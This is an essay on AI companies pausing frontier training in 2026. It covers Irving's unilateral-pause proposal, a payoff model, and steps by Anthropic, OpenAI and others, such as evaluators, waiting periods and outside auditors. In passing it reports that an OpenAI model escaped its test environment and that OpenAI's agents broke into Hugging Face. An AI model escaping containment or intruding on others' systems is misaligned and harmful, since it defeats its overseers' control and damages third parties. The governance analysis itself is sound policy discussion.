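In the limited pause that Geoffrey Irving proposed in November 2026, a company gives something up before anyone else has agreed to do the same. It stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, on its own terms. It then moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Meanwhile, it says it would like to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen its definition of the pause, gradually making it more compatible with what they do.

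Unlike a conditional pledger, which waits for its rivals to stop, Irving's company stops first and then waits to see whether its rivals follow, so they have something to react to.

Irving argues that a promise to pause later is not necessarily easier to get from a company than a pause now, because keeping the promise would mean acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals.

The events of August 2026 show how ambiguous such evidence can be. Suppose Anthropic had promised in July to pause whenever OpenAI did. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios later described the halt as covering only parts of OpenAI's frontier development. About two weeks after Heath's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within days it revealed that it had an even more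 powerful unreleased model. Anthropic's lawyers could have spent months arguing over whether the promise required it to stop in August and whether it could restart in September, but its managers could have decided to pause training without settling either question.

Being able to resume also makes stopping first less risky. In the assurance game, stopping together was worth 4, racing each other 2 and stopping alone 1. Suppose your rival will stop only after seeing you stop, and the chance that it then does so is *q*. If you keep racing, you get 2. If you stop for good, you can expect 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, which beats racing only if *q* is above one third. If you instead pause for a few weeks and resume if your rival hasn't followed, a failed attempt might leave you with 1.9, only slightly less than if you had kept racing. The pause is then worth 1.9 + 2.1*q*, which beats racing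 if *q* is above about 5 per cent.

Companies may also underestimate *q*. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post from June, argues that Anthropic's case against pausing alone ignores many of the effects a pause could have, because it assumes that a less cautious company would simply take the lead.

The most serious objection to Irving's plan is that the pause would come too early. Under Scott Alexander's Plan C, careful companies save their lead for the last moments before superintelligence, and pausing for a month in 2026 would leave them with a month less then. A board that has paused once for nothing may also be reluctant to try again.

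Rivals could make this worse by exploiting the rule for resuming. A rival that knows the pause will end unless it joins in can carry on for a few weeks, gain ground and lose nothing by refusing. If the lost ground reduces the value of a failed pause from 1.9 to 1.5, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival following is above 20 per cent.

The strength of the objection depends on how much of its lead a company gives up. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, during which other research continued, will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If that's roughly right, a company could stop frontier training runs for a few weeks and keep nearly all of its lead. But a rival can make the same estimate, and may see little reason to follow a company that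 has given up only two or three days. Stopping smaller experiments too would be more convincing, but much riskier for a company only two months ahead. I still expect a short pause limited to frontier training to be worth trying once, since the company would lose very little if it failed.

### What companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic first took a step of this kind in September, when it committed to embedded evaluators. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models and their risks, examine its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei describes the evaluators' job as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

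This required Anthropic to give up some secrecy. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That might alarm a regulator, though it may well have pleased investors, who were about to be offered shares. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that rivals have to rely on METR's word. The arrangement also didn't limit the pace of development, because evaluators in the role Amodei describes can report that a company is going too fast but can't make it slow down.

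On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry. The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

Lifland has estimated what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them throughout the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. His figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts:

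| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

He calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is also good practice for longer ones. Under it, Anthropic could keep training and could use each new model for this work from the fifteenth day.

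The training delay took more staff time. Anthropic moved people to security and monitoring, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. That was probably the most expensive step, because a company can't sell a model it hasn't released. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that investors punish any restraint.

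The delay resembles the start of Irving's plan, since Anthropic stopped a frontier training run on its own terms and moved staff to safety work. But Anthropic tied the length of the delay to its own progress in safety, not to anything its rivals did. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the delay is a real pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and was moving to the next stage of a normal cycle. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic showed them its training schedule and let them publish their findings.

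None of these steps changed Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz points out that a company racing towards superintelligence to lead a "Race to the Top" on safety encourages others to join both races.

OpenAI's partial halt came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on the models concerned, according to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*. OpenAI lost some training time and moved resources to safety, but the halt didn't keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long. Three days after the model's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

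OpenAI stopped because of an accident in its own systems. This is evidence that it will pause when something frightens it, which is valuable, but it is little evidence of whether it would pause because Anthropic or Google had. Its other efforts are mixed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI endorsed the employees' call for tools to slow the whole frontier. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, for compulsory outside audits. Such audits would make it easier for rivals to trust one another.

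Google, Meta and SpaceX, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's evaluators. Because all six companies are acting together, none gives the others much of an advantage. The agreement also doesn't require any of them to train models more slowly.

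Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, suggests building better groups in advance, so that a framework for coordinating people already exists when they need it. Auditors already working inside six competing companies would help anyone who later tried to verify a pause.

These steps weren't conditional on what rivals did, so the table applies the tests by treating each step as something a rival could be asked to match:

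| Step | Specific | Realistic for rivals | Outsiders can check | Helps to bring about a joint stop | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's evaluators** | Yes | Yes; Altman promised the same | Largely, through METR | Yes, by making other promises easier to verify | Some secrecy |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Yes | Yes | Only with inside access | A little, as practice | Up to a few weeks of progress |
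| **Anthropic's delay in training and release** | Partly; Anthropic decides when its models are safe enough | Yes, for a few weeks | The release pause, yes; the training delay, only with inside access | A little, by example | Sales, staff time and a few days of progress |
| **OpenAI's partial halt** | No; accounts of what stopped differ | Yes, for a few weeks | Not from the public accounts | A little, by example | Some training time |
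| **The six-company agreement** | Yes, with a date | Yes; all six have agreed | Partly, once the auditors start | Yes, if the auditors can later verify a pause | Little |

Amodei's December pledge to support a global pause does worse on the first two tests than most of these smaller steps, because it doesn't define a pause and it depends on China. Anthropic's spending on evaluators and security counts in its favour on cost, but its insistence on keeping export controls counts against it on the fourth test.

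A more modest pledge could pass all five tests. Anthropic could promise to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days within a month of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreeing to do the same, with evaluators inside each company reporting any breach. The promise would specify the rivals and what they had to do, and it wouldn't depend on China agreeing. Anthropic would already be making part of the sacrifice through its existing wait, and it could start working towards an agreement by sending the other two companies a draft. So far Amodei has said only that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.
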